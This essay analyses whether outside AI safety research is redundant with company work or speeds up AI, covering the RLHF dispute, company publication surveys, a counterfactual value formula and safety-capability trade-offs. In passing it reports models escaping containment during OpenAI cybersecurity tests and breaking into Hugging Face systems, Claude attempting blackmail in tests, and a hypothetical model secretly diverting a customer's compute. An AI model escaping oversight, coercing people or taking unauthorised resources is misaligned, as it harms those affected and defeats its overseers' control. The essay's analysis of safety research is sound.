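# AI safety research that is neither commercially redundant nor capability-enhancing

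## The dilemma, and what would escape it

AI safety research is meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Some of it deals with people who misuse these systems, and some with systems that are misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what their developers intended. Some researchers work at the AI companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others work in universities, charities and government institutes, often with philanthropic or public funding.

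People who do or fund this outside work face two objections. One is that it is commercially redundant: AI companies would have done the same research, and used it, at about the same time without outside effort, since a model that misbehaves is hard to sell. The other objection concerns capability spillover, the extent to which safety research makes AI systems more generally able or brings more able systems sooner. Both are claims about the research's counterfactual contribution, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Combined, they make a dilemma:

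1. AI companies carry out, without outside help, the safety research that helps them.
2. They adopt other safety research only if it makes their AI more useful.
3. Whatever makes AI more useful hastens more capable AI.
4. So outside safety research either adds nothing or hastens the technology whose dangers it addresses.

Taken literally, the argument undermines itself. If AI companies would anyway do all the research that makes AI more useful, because it helps them, then no work remains that is both new and useful to them. The dilemma makes sense only if companies sometimes miss or delay profitable research, which makes it largely an argument about timing.

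Markets reward some safety work. *When is AI safety research harmful*, an early forum essay that raises both objections, gives the example of stopping a language model from saying racist things. Only a few firms can build commercially viable large language models, the fix may not carry over to other safety problems, and the firm that pays for it keeps much of the benefit. Theory about how intelligent agents behave in general, or about how several AI systems might fail together, is at the opposite extreme. Anyone can use such results without using them up, so they are close to a public good, which private buyers underfund because its benefits also reach people who did not pay. The claim that companies already do what helps them is therefore most believable for narrow faults in products on sale, and less believable as the benefits spread to competitors and to people who aren't customers of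 any of these companies.

Useful safety research also does not necessarily speed up AI. The same essay separates two meanings of capability: the range of things a system can do, and people's ability to get what they want by using it. Safety research nearly always helps people get what they want, because it tries to prevent systems from ignoring their intentions, but it need not widen the range of things a system can do. But research can speed up AI without adding any ability. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) assumes that company leaders and policymakers hold a system back while they can see unsolved problems in it. Solving those problems would then remove their reason to wait and leave less time for the problems they have not noticed. A commenter doubted the assumption, observing that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a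 week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy systems despite visible problems, solving those problems cannot bring deployment forward by much.

### The dispute over human feedback

The standard example in this debate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI on people's judgements when nobody can write the goal as a formula. In the basic version, described in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compares two short stretches of a system's behaviour, and the system learns what to aim for from many of these comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a large language model, in three steps. First, hired labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate these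 answers. The labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, adjusted the language model towards answers that the reward model rated highly.

The results show why critics speak of spillover. Alignment training gave people far more of what they wanted from a system whose underlying abilities hardly changed. Labellers preferred the answers of an alignment-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning stage took about 1.6% of the computing used for GPT-3's initial training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more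 cost-effective than training larger models. On several public tests of language ability, however, the alignment-trained models did slightly worse than GPT-3, a loss that the team could reduce but not remove.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021. He defended the research in early 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. He recalled that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they were not interested in the deeper ways such training might fail. He argued that somebody had to make the simple version work before anyone could study its failures or build more ambitious methods on it. On the question of harm, he said that RLHF had so far mattered little to companies' earnings, that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would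 have developed RLHF anyway as its commercial value grew. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have left people underestimating AI for longer and made the later correction more abrupt. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI in those years had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT alone was worth roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The critic argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF was almost the only thing that separated it from GPT-3. The critic also disputed that other laboratories were about to set up RLHF themselves, saying that no other leading one had done so except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

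Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a conversational assistant, because anyone could easily try it, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He argued that training on good sample dialogues would have had much the same effect, and that the public would have caught up by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but after learning that the critic was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, he accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 per cent. They still disagreed about how much the ChatGPT release had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Christiano thought one to four weeks, while the critic thought eight to sixteen and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.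 Both estimates are guesses, but they put the spillover from the best-known case in the field at between days and a few months.

Later experience has gone against Christiano on one technical point. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts that many papers after ChatGPT offered approximate substitutes based on imitating sample answers, but the field came to believe that strong models could not easily do without RLHF and related methods. This history is also relevant to the claim that companies do whatever helps them, because many doubted that they needed RLHF even after ChatGPT had shown what it could do. Lambert judges that the early adopters came out ahead. By the end of 2023, some training on preferences had become a basic requirement for releasing a good model. But all this happened after ChatGPT was released, so it doesn't show how long companies would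 have taken if nobody at OpenAI had begun in 2017.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the defence that "others would do it anyway". It argues that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the frontier and they faced little commercial pressure. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means having a model write out its reasoning step by step. A small circle of hobbyists knew of the technique for a few years before it became common knowledge, and laboratories began training models to use it only after that. Conjecture adds that early gains compound, since progress is roughly exponential at first, and that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses their own.

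Suppose capability compounds as *e*<sup>*gt*</sup>, where *t* is time and *g* is the growth rate. Research that puts the field ahead by a time *d* changes the curve to *e*<sup>*g*(*t*+*d*)</sup>. The gap in capability widens for as long as growth lasts, but the field reaches any given danger level exactly *d* sooner, however early the research came. Early research brings that level forward by more than *d* only if it also raises the growth rate, for instance by attracting money and competitors. The critic believed ChatGPT had done this, so Conjecture's case relies on the same disputed facts about investment.

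### Why the charges weaken each other

It is hard to argue that the same piece of work is both highly redundant and a major source of acceleration. Suppose an outside group publishes a safeguard in January that a company would have built for itself by April. The world gets the safeguard three months early, along with any commercial lift it provides. If each month of earlier protection is worth *s* and each month of earlier commercial lift does harm *a*, the net effect of coming *d* months early is about *d*(*s* − *a*). The more redundant the work, the smaller *d* becomes, which shrinks both the benefit and the harm. Whether the work does net good or harm still depends on whether *s* is larger than *a*.

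Defenders face the same constraint. They cannot take credit for years of added safety and then, when asked about acceleration, reply that somebody else would have done the work within months. The critic of RLHF made a similar complaint, that people had told him their work on it probably would not happen otherwise. Christiano's own position was consistent. He said that RLHF was bound to come, and that having it early was valuable because it let people get started on what came next.

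The cancelling is imperfect, partly because of the effect on growth rates and partly because of the company's budget. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that a company that no longer has to pay for a piece of safety work can spend the money on making its models more capable. Redundant work may thus do some harm, though probably very little as long as safety takes a small part of what these companies spend.

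### The risk that nobody uses the work

Research that companies would not do for many years, and that gives them nothing to sell, avoids both objections but may go unread. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI use "alignment tax" for the performance a developer gives up to make a model better aligned, and they warn that a technique with a high tax might never be adopted. Wei Dai expects the same of solutions to problems that decision-makers do not yet understand. In a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens argues that policy research, like technical research, reduces risk only when governments and AI companies act on it.

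Partial adoption has its own dangers. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that without regulation, cautious companies will adopt burdensome safeguards and fall behind, while reckless ones will skip them and take the lead. The argument depends on safety measures slowing companies down appreciably, which the post concedes is perhaps its weakest premise.

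Still, a company will sometimes adopt a safety measure without the commercial reason the dilemma assumes it needs, because the measure takes few resources. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagines a careless AI company in which ten employees worry seriously about misalignment. With perhaps 3 per cent of the company's computing power, they could introduce measures that take few resources and don't disrupt their colleagues' work. A commenter with experience of Google thought even this too hopeful, arguing that almost every useful safeguard makes somebody's work harder and that the ten would get perhaps 0.3 per cent of the computing power, or about 1 per cent if they were unusually well chosen.

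Safety research can also escape the dilemma through pressure on companies. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes companies giving way to employees who might quit, outside assessors, regulators and the public. This exposes the main gap in the dilemma, which treats a developer seeking a more useful product as the only possible user of safety research. Research can be useful without improving anyone's AI. A regulator could use a finding to block a release, and a court could use it to decide who is liable for an accident. Another government might want it before signing an agreement, and the public might want it before trusting a product. The company itself may need it to decide whether to release a model.

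Outside pressure does change what kind of research gets used. Redwood Research warns that a company under such pressure will adopt whatever satisfies the people applying it, who may have poor judgement about which measures reduce risk. Research for such a company therefore has to produce results that outsiders can understand and check. There is at least some official demand for this kind of research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists risk assessment first, including the evaluation of systems and of the risk of losing control over them.

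Four kinds of work might escape the dilemma in this way. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or by acting autonomously. Alignment audits systematically investigate whether a model has unintended behaviour, including hidden objectives, which it pursues but does not reveal when asked. Control consists of safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is misaligned. The company remains the main user of control, but Redwood Research argues that outsiders can check such safeguards more reliably than they can check alignment. Verification research develops methods for outsiders, such as regulators or foreign governments, to establish what an AI developer has done or is doing.

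## When companies would do the work anyway

Whether outside research is commercially redundant depends on what companies would have used without it, and when. A company may study a safeguard and publish a paper about it but never apply it to its own models. An outside group that then gets the safeguard into use has added something, even if the company had the idea first. Companies eventually do a lot of useful research themselves, so an outside group adds far more by delivering a safeguard five years early than by delivering it two weeks early.

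Research is redundant if companies would do it anyway, and crowded if many people already work on the subject. If hundreds of academics study a problem that no company intends to act on, another group would find little left to discover, but it wouldn't duplicate any company's work. Research on a fault can also be redundant when nobody is working on it yet, if companies will fix the fault within weeks of its first appearance in a product. Funders can measure crowdedness by counting papers and researchers, but to judge redundancy they have to guess what companies would do if the outside group did not exist.

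A simple formula makes the guess explicit:

value = *V* × [(1 − *p*) × *H* + *p* × *T*]

Here *V* is the value of having the research in use for one month, and *p* is the chance that a company would do the work and use it anyway. The research matters for *H* months. The world gains all *H* months if no company would do the work, but only *T* months if one would.

Two hypothetical projects each have *V* = 1 and *H* = 36. The first fixes a fault that irritates paying customers, so *p* is 0.9 and the outside group is only 3 months ahead (*T* = 3). Its value is 0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.3. The second develops a method for checking companies' claims about their models. Its *p* is 0.2 and its *T* is 12, so its value is 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 12 = 31.2, about five times as much.

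More than half of the first project's value (3.6 out of 6.3) comes from the one-in-ten chance that no company would have done the work, so small errors in *p* matter a good deal. If *p* is 0.8 rather than 0.9, the project's value rises to 9.6, a bigger gain than the outside group would get by doubling its lead to 6 months. A funder who argues that the labs will do the work anyway needs to state how confident they are.

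The formula isn't enough to decide which project to fund, because *V* can differ too. A fix for a fault that affects hundreds of millions of users might be worth more than five times as much per month as a specialised checking method. The formula also applies only if somebody uses the outside research from the start. If the checking method has only a one-in-five chance of being used, its expected value falls to about 6.2, slightly below that of the customer fix. Value per month can also change over time, since a safeguard may be worth far more in the month before a company deploys a dangerous system than in the month after the safeguard is invented.

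### What companies have published

Companies' publications and incentives give some indication of *p*, which nobody can observe directly. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined both for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They searched the companies' websites and a large public archive of research papers for work on "safe AI development", meaning the development of systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and assigned each to the single category that best fitted its title and abstract.

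They then considered three incentives for companies to do each type of research. The first was reputation, since a good safety record attracts staff and customers, and an accident can drive them away. The second was regulation, since companies may need the research to comply. The third was usefulness, since some safety research also improves the product. They left out the personal values of company leaders and staff, partly because it was unclear how these would affect which research companies chose.

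| Category | Papers | Share | Effect on usefulness, as Delaney and colleagues judged it | Outlook for company effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Makes systems much more helpful | Likely to stay high |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) | 19 | 24% | Indirect, through better understanding of models | Likely to stay high |
| Robustness (avoiding failures on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% | Opens up uses where failure is costly | Likely to stay high |
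| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | May reveal ways to make models more capable | Likely to stay high |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some remedies could make systems less useful | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Makes answers more reliable | Some increase |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees) | 2 | 3% | Unlikely in the near term | Likely to stay low |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% | Little, beyond allowing wider deployment | Some increase |
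| Model organisms (deliberately flawed models, built for study) | 1 | 1% | Little | Likely to stay low |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% | Helps AI agents work together | Likely to stay low |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Little, beyond allowing wider deployment | Some increase |

Nearly two thirds of the papers belong to the top two categories, human feedback and interpretability. Commercial motives alone would lead companies to concentrate on human feedback, but they explain the interpretability work less well because its commercial benefits are indirect. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's history and values. A category can therefore look well covered even though it depends on one company's priorities.

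Delaney and colleagues expected three categories to stay neglected. Model organisms of misalignment offer little commercial benefit and some legal danger, since a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research had shown that the product might be unsafe. Such work can also alarm the public and encourage regulation. Companies may have little incentive to work on multi-agent safety because it may be unclear whom to blame when several companies' systems cause an accident together. Safety by design takes too long to suit companies that have invested heavily in the present way of building AI. The team concluded that all three might progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities. But they also credited Anthropic's researchers with pioneering the study of model organisms, so the commercial incentives they list don't fully explain what companies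 do.

Control had no papers either, but Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take more interest in it. They saw nothing in it that conflicted with companies' incentives, and thought companies would be more likely to pursue it if outside researchers showed that it was promising. If a company does adopt a method that outsiders developed, it can seem in hindsight that the company would have developed it anyway. But the *p* in the formula has to refer to a world without the outside work, where the company might never have become interested.

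Safety evaluations had more papers and a strong regulatory incentive behind them, but the team still recommended outside support. A company has reason to design tests that its own models will pass, and evaluators it pays may too. The formula ignores this difference in quality. Suppose that in the first invented case the company's version would have been worth only 0.8 a month, and the better outside version replaces it. The outside work then adds 0.2 a month for the remaining 33 months, on top of its 3-month lead. The project's value rises from 6.3 to about 12.2, even though *p* is still 0.9.

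The count mainly misses unpublished work. Companies may keep research private because publishing it would help competitors or foreign governments, or because nobody has time to write it up. Delaney and colleagues thought that robustness research was especially likely to stay private, since publishing a defence can help attackers evade it. The search rules also missed some public work. Google DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents, and had a team on game theory and multi-agent research, so the zero for multi-agent safety understates its interest. Leaving out such work makes the estimate of *p* too low. Counting papers can also make the estimate too high, because a company may never use a method it publishes.

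*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and identifies 1,178 of them as being about safety and reliability. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and come from five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. Unlike Delaney and colleagues' study, this one includes research on systems already in public use. Companies contributed 383 of the safety and reliability papers and universities 795. Adjusted for shared authorship, about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'.

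The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Using a keyword search, Strauss and colleagues estimated that only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-stakes problems of deployment, such as medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They attribute the shortage of company research on these problems largely to commercial motives, and partly to a focus on existential risk. They point out that detailed records of how people use a product can reveal bias or manipulation, which companies would rather not publicize.

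The small difference between 4% and 6% suggests that commercial motives are not the whole explanation. University researchers neglect these subjects almost as much, perhaps because they cannot get data on how people use the products. For some of the subjects, a low count probably reflects secrecy more than neglect. The team's list includes false statements and coding errors by AI models, which customers notice quickly, so companies have a strong reason to work on them. Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that companies and universities published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. As companies publish less, the number of papers becomes a less reliable measure of their research.

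Companies have meanwhile made more formal promises about safety. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks as their models become more capable. Most such measures were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. A voluntary plan to run a test makes a company more likely to do it without outside help, but less so than a legal duty would, because the company can revise the plan when it becomes inconvenient.

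### Why companies do too little of the safety work they want

A company can sincerely want safer AI and still spend too little on it. Suppose a research project costs $10 million. It would save the company $4 million in expected accidents and lost customers, save rival companies $8 million, and spare everyone else $30 million of expected harm. The project is worth $42 million to the world, but the company would lose $6 million by paying for it. Because *p* depends on the company's $4 million benefit rather than the total, very valuable research can still be unlikely to happen.

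Most of the benefit in this example goes to third parties, people who neither sell the AI nor necessarily use it. Courts could in principle make the company pay for harm to them, which would give it a reason to prevent that harm. But a company can't pay more than its total assets, so the threat of being sued gives it no reason to care about damage beyond that amount. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their files, but each gains almost nothing personally by choosing the supplier that adds slightly less to a risk facing all of humanity. Still, commercial and catastrophic risks overlap considerably. For example, a model that secretly diverts a customer's computing power to its own tasks is a nuisance to that customer and may be an early sign of much more dangerous behavior.

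The rest of the outside benefit goes to rivals, because findings spread as researchers change jobs and read each other's papers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that AI safety research is especially prone to this. Economists find that intangible assets, such as algorithms, benefit other firms more often than physical assets do, and safety research consists mostly of intangibles. Companies also have to pay for exploratory research before they know whether it will work. Trout distinguishes this research from gradual improvements to established methods like RLHF, which companies have refined extensively. The undersupply should be worst in research into new approaches.

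Competition makes the problem worse. Many AI companies depend on investors who expect rapid growth, and Trout thinks the threat of falling behind is more vivid to their managers than the threat of a rare catastrophe. As evidence of general underinvestment, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. When the question mentioned biased AI decisions as an example of safety research, the total stayed about the same but fewer people chose "much more", which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are particularly neglected. The change in wording is weak evidence for that conclusion. The survey also measures only what experts want, so it cannot establish that spillovers or competition caused the shortfall. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks,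 partly because an insurer owned by the AI companies could do safety research for all of them.

Companies do sometimes overcome this kind of problem together. They share a reputation, so a company that saves money by being careless can damage the whole industry. Trout compares AI with nuclear power in the United States after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Plant operators realised that another accident anywhere would hurt them all, so they set up a body to inspect plants, carry out research and spread good practice. The industry's insurer, which the operators own, sells policies only to members of that body. A similar arrangement among AI companies would raise *p* for research that none of them would fund alone. But the nuclear industry acted only after a serious accident, and its efforts were backed by government regulators who could revoke licences.

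### Sharing findings and keeping them secret

The effect of this underinvestment depends partly on what companies do with the findings they have. One argument is that they should share safety research more readily than other research. If a chatbot can't solve a customer's problem, the customer can try a competitor's and see whether it is better. But if a chatbot tries to blackmail a customer, the competitor will struggle to prove that its own product is safer, because such failures are rare, and the customer may lose trust in AI generally. Each company therefore gains from helping its rivals avoid disasters, though it will still underinvest because much of the benefit of its spending goes to them. The argument is weaker for features that customers can easily compare, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests.

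Companies also have reasons not to publish safety research. A company that competes on reliability may not want rivals to copy its methods. Some safety research, particularly on supervising models whose work people struggle to judge, also makes models more capable. Publication can bring bad press too. When Anthropic reported that its model Claude had attempted blackmail in tests, some of the coverage criticised Claude, although Anthropic had been unusually open about the behaviour. Writing a paper also takes weeks, and many improvements seem too small to be worth the effort.

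Companies appear to differ in how freely they publish. Press reports in April 2025 described a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Former researchers there said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or show its Gemini models in a poor light. In an account published in July 2025, someone who had worked at OpenAI said that much of its safety work was unpublished. Researchers at Anthropic have said they are generally free to publish but weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. These are accounts by individuals, and some are now more than a year old.

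When a company keeps its research secret, the same work done outside can be redundant for that company and new to the others. Suppose three companies would each account for a third of the value of the second invented project, and one of them already uses the method in secret. The outside version gives that company nothing. For the other two, if *p* is still 0.2 and *T* still 12 months, it is worth two thirds of 31.2, or 20.8. An outside group that learns that "a lab already has this" should ask whether the other companies have it too, and whether the one that does will let anyone check the method.

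### Commercial demand and the Hugging Face incident

An argument from September 2026 raises a further difficulty for outside funders. The premise is that a company funds safety work until another dollar spent on safety brings no more commercial benefit than another dollar spent on capabilities. If the company therefore wants $100 million worth of safety work and a charity provides $10 million worth of the same kind, the company can cut its own spending to $90 million and put the remaining $10 million into capabilities, leaving total safety effort unchanged. In the formula, *p* is then close to 1 and *T* is close to 0.

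This is compatible with the claim that companies spend too little. They underspend because of spillovers and third-party harms, and the September argument explains why paying for more of the same work may not raise total spending. The argument does not apply to research that mainly prevents catastrophes and does little for a company's commercial interests, or to people who would do a job more carefully than the employees who would otherwise do it. Its proponent also concedes that the effect has probably mattered little so far, because until recently companies had weak commercial reasons to do work relevant to catastrophic risk.

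The argument's weak point is its assumption that outside research replaces company research. Some outside research leads companies to do more safety work by making it cheaper. If an outside group finds a way to monitor AI systems at half the price, a company may decide to monitor more of them, and its spending on safety could even rise. Replacement is most likely when outsiders produce a finished product that the company would otherwise have made or bought, such as training examples that teach a model to refuse a certain type of request.

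*Notes on risk compensation* models a related possibility, that a company responds to better safety by making riskier choices, as a driver with good brakes might drive faster. In the model, these choices can cancel some or all of the added safety, or even increase the overall risk. The result depends heavily on what the people in charge want and how they weigh the risks, so the model shows only that the effect is possible. The second part of the September argument is that preventing small failures removes warning signs that might otherwise prompt companies and governments to act.

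Commercial demand for safety can also change quickly, as it did in the summer of 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests that July, several OpenAI models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

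OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, says that the incident had added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company also introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which OpenAI said it would not pass on to customers. By November, according to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026), the company was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use involving tools.

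These figures describe spending on safeguards, not research, and the 20% applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. Still, they show a company accepting a large cost and delaying its products for safety. The commercial self-interest assumed in the dilemma would explain this only if OpenAI expected another incident to cost even more. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to the incident, because OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as its models improved, and not simply a reaction to the breach.

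Whatever its cause, the change reduced the value of starting certain projects. Before the incident, an outside group planning a tool for monitoring AI agents inside OpenAI might have put *p* at 0.5 and *T* at 12 months, giving a value of 24 with *V* = 1 and *H* = 36. If the incident raised *p* to 0.9 and cut *T* to 3 months, the value would fall to 6.3. These numbers are invented, but the drop in value is clear enough for work that closely resembles what OpenAI was now building itself. The effect would be smaller for tools aimed at other companies, such as Anthropic, which said in August that it saw no need to slow down. Outside researchers who had finished a monitoring tool for OpenAI before July were better placed, because OpenAI now had a use for methods it could apply immediately.

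## How safety research can speed up AI, and how to measure it

Researchers can compare capability spillover between projects most easily by measuring how much sooner AI reaches a given level of ability because of the work. If an index of general ability rises by 12 points a year, and a safety technique adds 2 points to any model that uses it, the technique brings each level forward by two months. If companies would have found the same improvement a year later, the two-month lead normally disappears after that year. Estimating spillover therefore requires guessing what companies would have done without the research, as estimating redundancy does.

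Safety research can speed up AI through at least five channels, shown here with invented examples:

1. A technique improves models in general. A team trains a model to reread its plans for dangerous steps, and the habit also helps it catch mistakes in mathematics and code.
2. A test becomes a target. An institute publishes 300 tasks to find out whether models can run a computer network unsupervised. Companies start training models on similar tasks and advertising their scores.
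3. Developers reuse a measurement as a training signal. Researchers build a detector for false statements in order to catch deceptive models. A company rewards its next model for setting off the detector less often, and the model becomes more accurate.
4. A safeguard permits deployment that would otherwise wait. A university group invents a filter that blocks questions about making viruses. A company that had planned to hold a model back until autumn releases it in spring and spends the extra revenue on chips.
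5. Published results draw investment. A charity warns that a model has found hundreds of unknown flaws in banking software. A fund manager reads the warning and buys a stake in the model's developer.

The virus filter and the banking report don't make any model more capable. They speed up AI only through revenue and investment, so a researcher who tests models before and after the work would find no spillover.

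### A more capable model or a better product

A model can become more valuable as a product without gaining new capabilities. Customers may pay more for it because it is more predictable, or the company may become willing to sell it after previously considering it too risky.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show the difference. In April the company announced Claude Mythos but kept it from the public because hackers could use it to break into computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Anthropic said a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer questions on some topics. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers would get another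 model, Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic deliberately made the public product less able than Mythos 5 on sensitive topics, but could sell it to everybody.

A safety method can also improve a product without weakening its other abilities. Researchers often use probes, small classifiers that detect a concept in a model's internal activity, to monitor the model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead used probes for false claims as the reward in reinforcement learning on Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small Google model. With the probes running alongside it, the trained model was 58% less likely to state invented facts, and it kept its performance on standard tests. Customers would value such a model more even though it had gained no general ability.

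Better products can still speed up the development of more capable ones, since revenue pays for staff and computing power. The effect depends on whether a lack of money was slowing the company down. Extra sales do little to speed up a company that can already pay for every chip it can get.

### The balance of safety and capabilities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) suggests a way to judge safety work by its side effects. It starts from the observation that general ability can help or harm safety. A more intelligent system may avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if it pursues the wrong goal or works for the wrong person. Raising a model's safety score by making it more intelligent therefore has an unclear effect on total risk.

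Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on safety and the same on general capability, while model C scores higher on both. They call C's extra capability a "capabilities externality" and advise safety researchers to aim for B. They argue that safety researchers can leave capability to the many other people already working on it.

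Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure how much a method advances its safety goal, and then how much it changes scores that correlate with general capability, such as image recognition accuracy. They speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio". Comparing each model with the ordinary trend works better than calculating a literal ratio, which would be undefined for model B because its capability gain is zero. The comparison also fits their view that safety research should improve safety more than would have happened by default.

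Suppose model A scores 60 on safety and 70 on capability, and ordinary models average 60 on safety at a capability of 70 and 68 at a capability of 80. If model B scores 75 on safety and 70 on capability, it beats the trend by 15 points. If model C scores 75 on safety and 80 on capability, it beats the trend by 7.

The same reasoning applies within a research topic. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty (saying what one believes). Accuracy is a general capability, so they recommend working on the other two. They are also wary of training models on what users prefer, because users prefer smarter models.

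Hendrycks and Mazeika answer three objections. Some researchers say they must advance capabilities in order to study some long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already enough neglected problems to study, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the more capable systems. Christiano disputes this in his defence of RLHF. To companies that want to race ahead because they trust their own motives, they reply that a lasting lead is doubtful and that the resources might do more good in safety research. They give the least attention to the objection that safety work could create false confidence and bring deployment forward. They treat this mainly as a danger to watch for later, because many companies had no credible safety effort at the time. Their two measurements would not detect it, because they describe a model, not the decision to release it.

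Before-and-after tests of this kind can show a large loss of capability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained s1.1-32B, a model that reasons at length, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. When the examples were short, direct refusals, the share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. That was lower than the original model's accuracy before it was trained to reason at length. Examples with longer reasoning reduced accuracy by only 7 points but left the share of harmful answers at 30.8%.

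This loss is a form of the alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), a later paper on avoiding the tax, counts it as zero whenever a model's reasoning stays the same or improves. A method that raised reasoning by 10 points would therefore have the same tax as one that changed nothing, so anyone looking for spillover also has to record gains.

Removing a tax may itself be a spillover, depending on what the company would otherwise have done. If it would have released the safety-trained model despite the loss of capability, a method that avoids the loss results in a more capable model being released. If it would have skipped the safety training, the method makes the released model safer but no more capable.

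### Correlations across many models

A before-and-after test requires training the model twice. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing existing models. It examines whether popular safety tests measure anything other than general ability. If they don't, a company could present a more capable model as a safer one, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

The study began with a table of scores, the benchmark matrix *B*, in which *B<sub>ij</sub>* is the score of model *i* on test *j*. The 12 tests were standard measures of capability in subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medicine. The main analysis used 26 chat models, which developers had tuned to follow instructions, and a separate analysis used 27 base models without this tuning.

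Next they rescaled each test's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test would not count for more merely because its scores were more spread out. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. If *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of test *j*, the capability score of model *i* is

*C<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *B<sub>ij</sub>w<sub>j</sub>*

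This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores and 78% in the base models'. One of the study's co-authors thought a simple average of the tests would give similar results, though the principal component gives more weight to tests that separate the models well.

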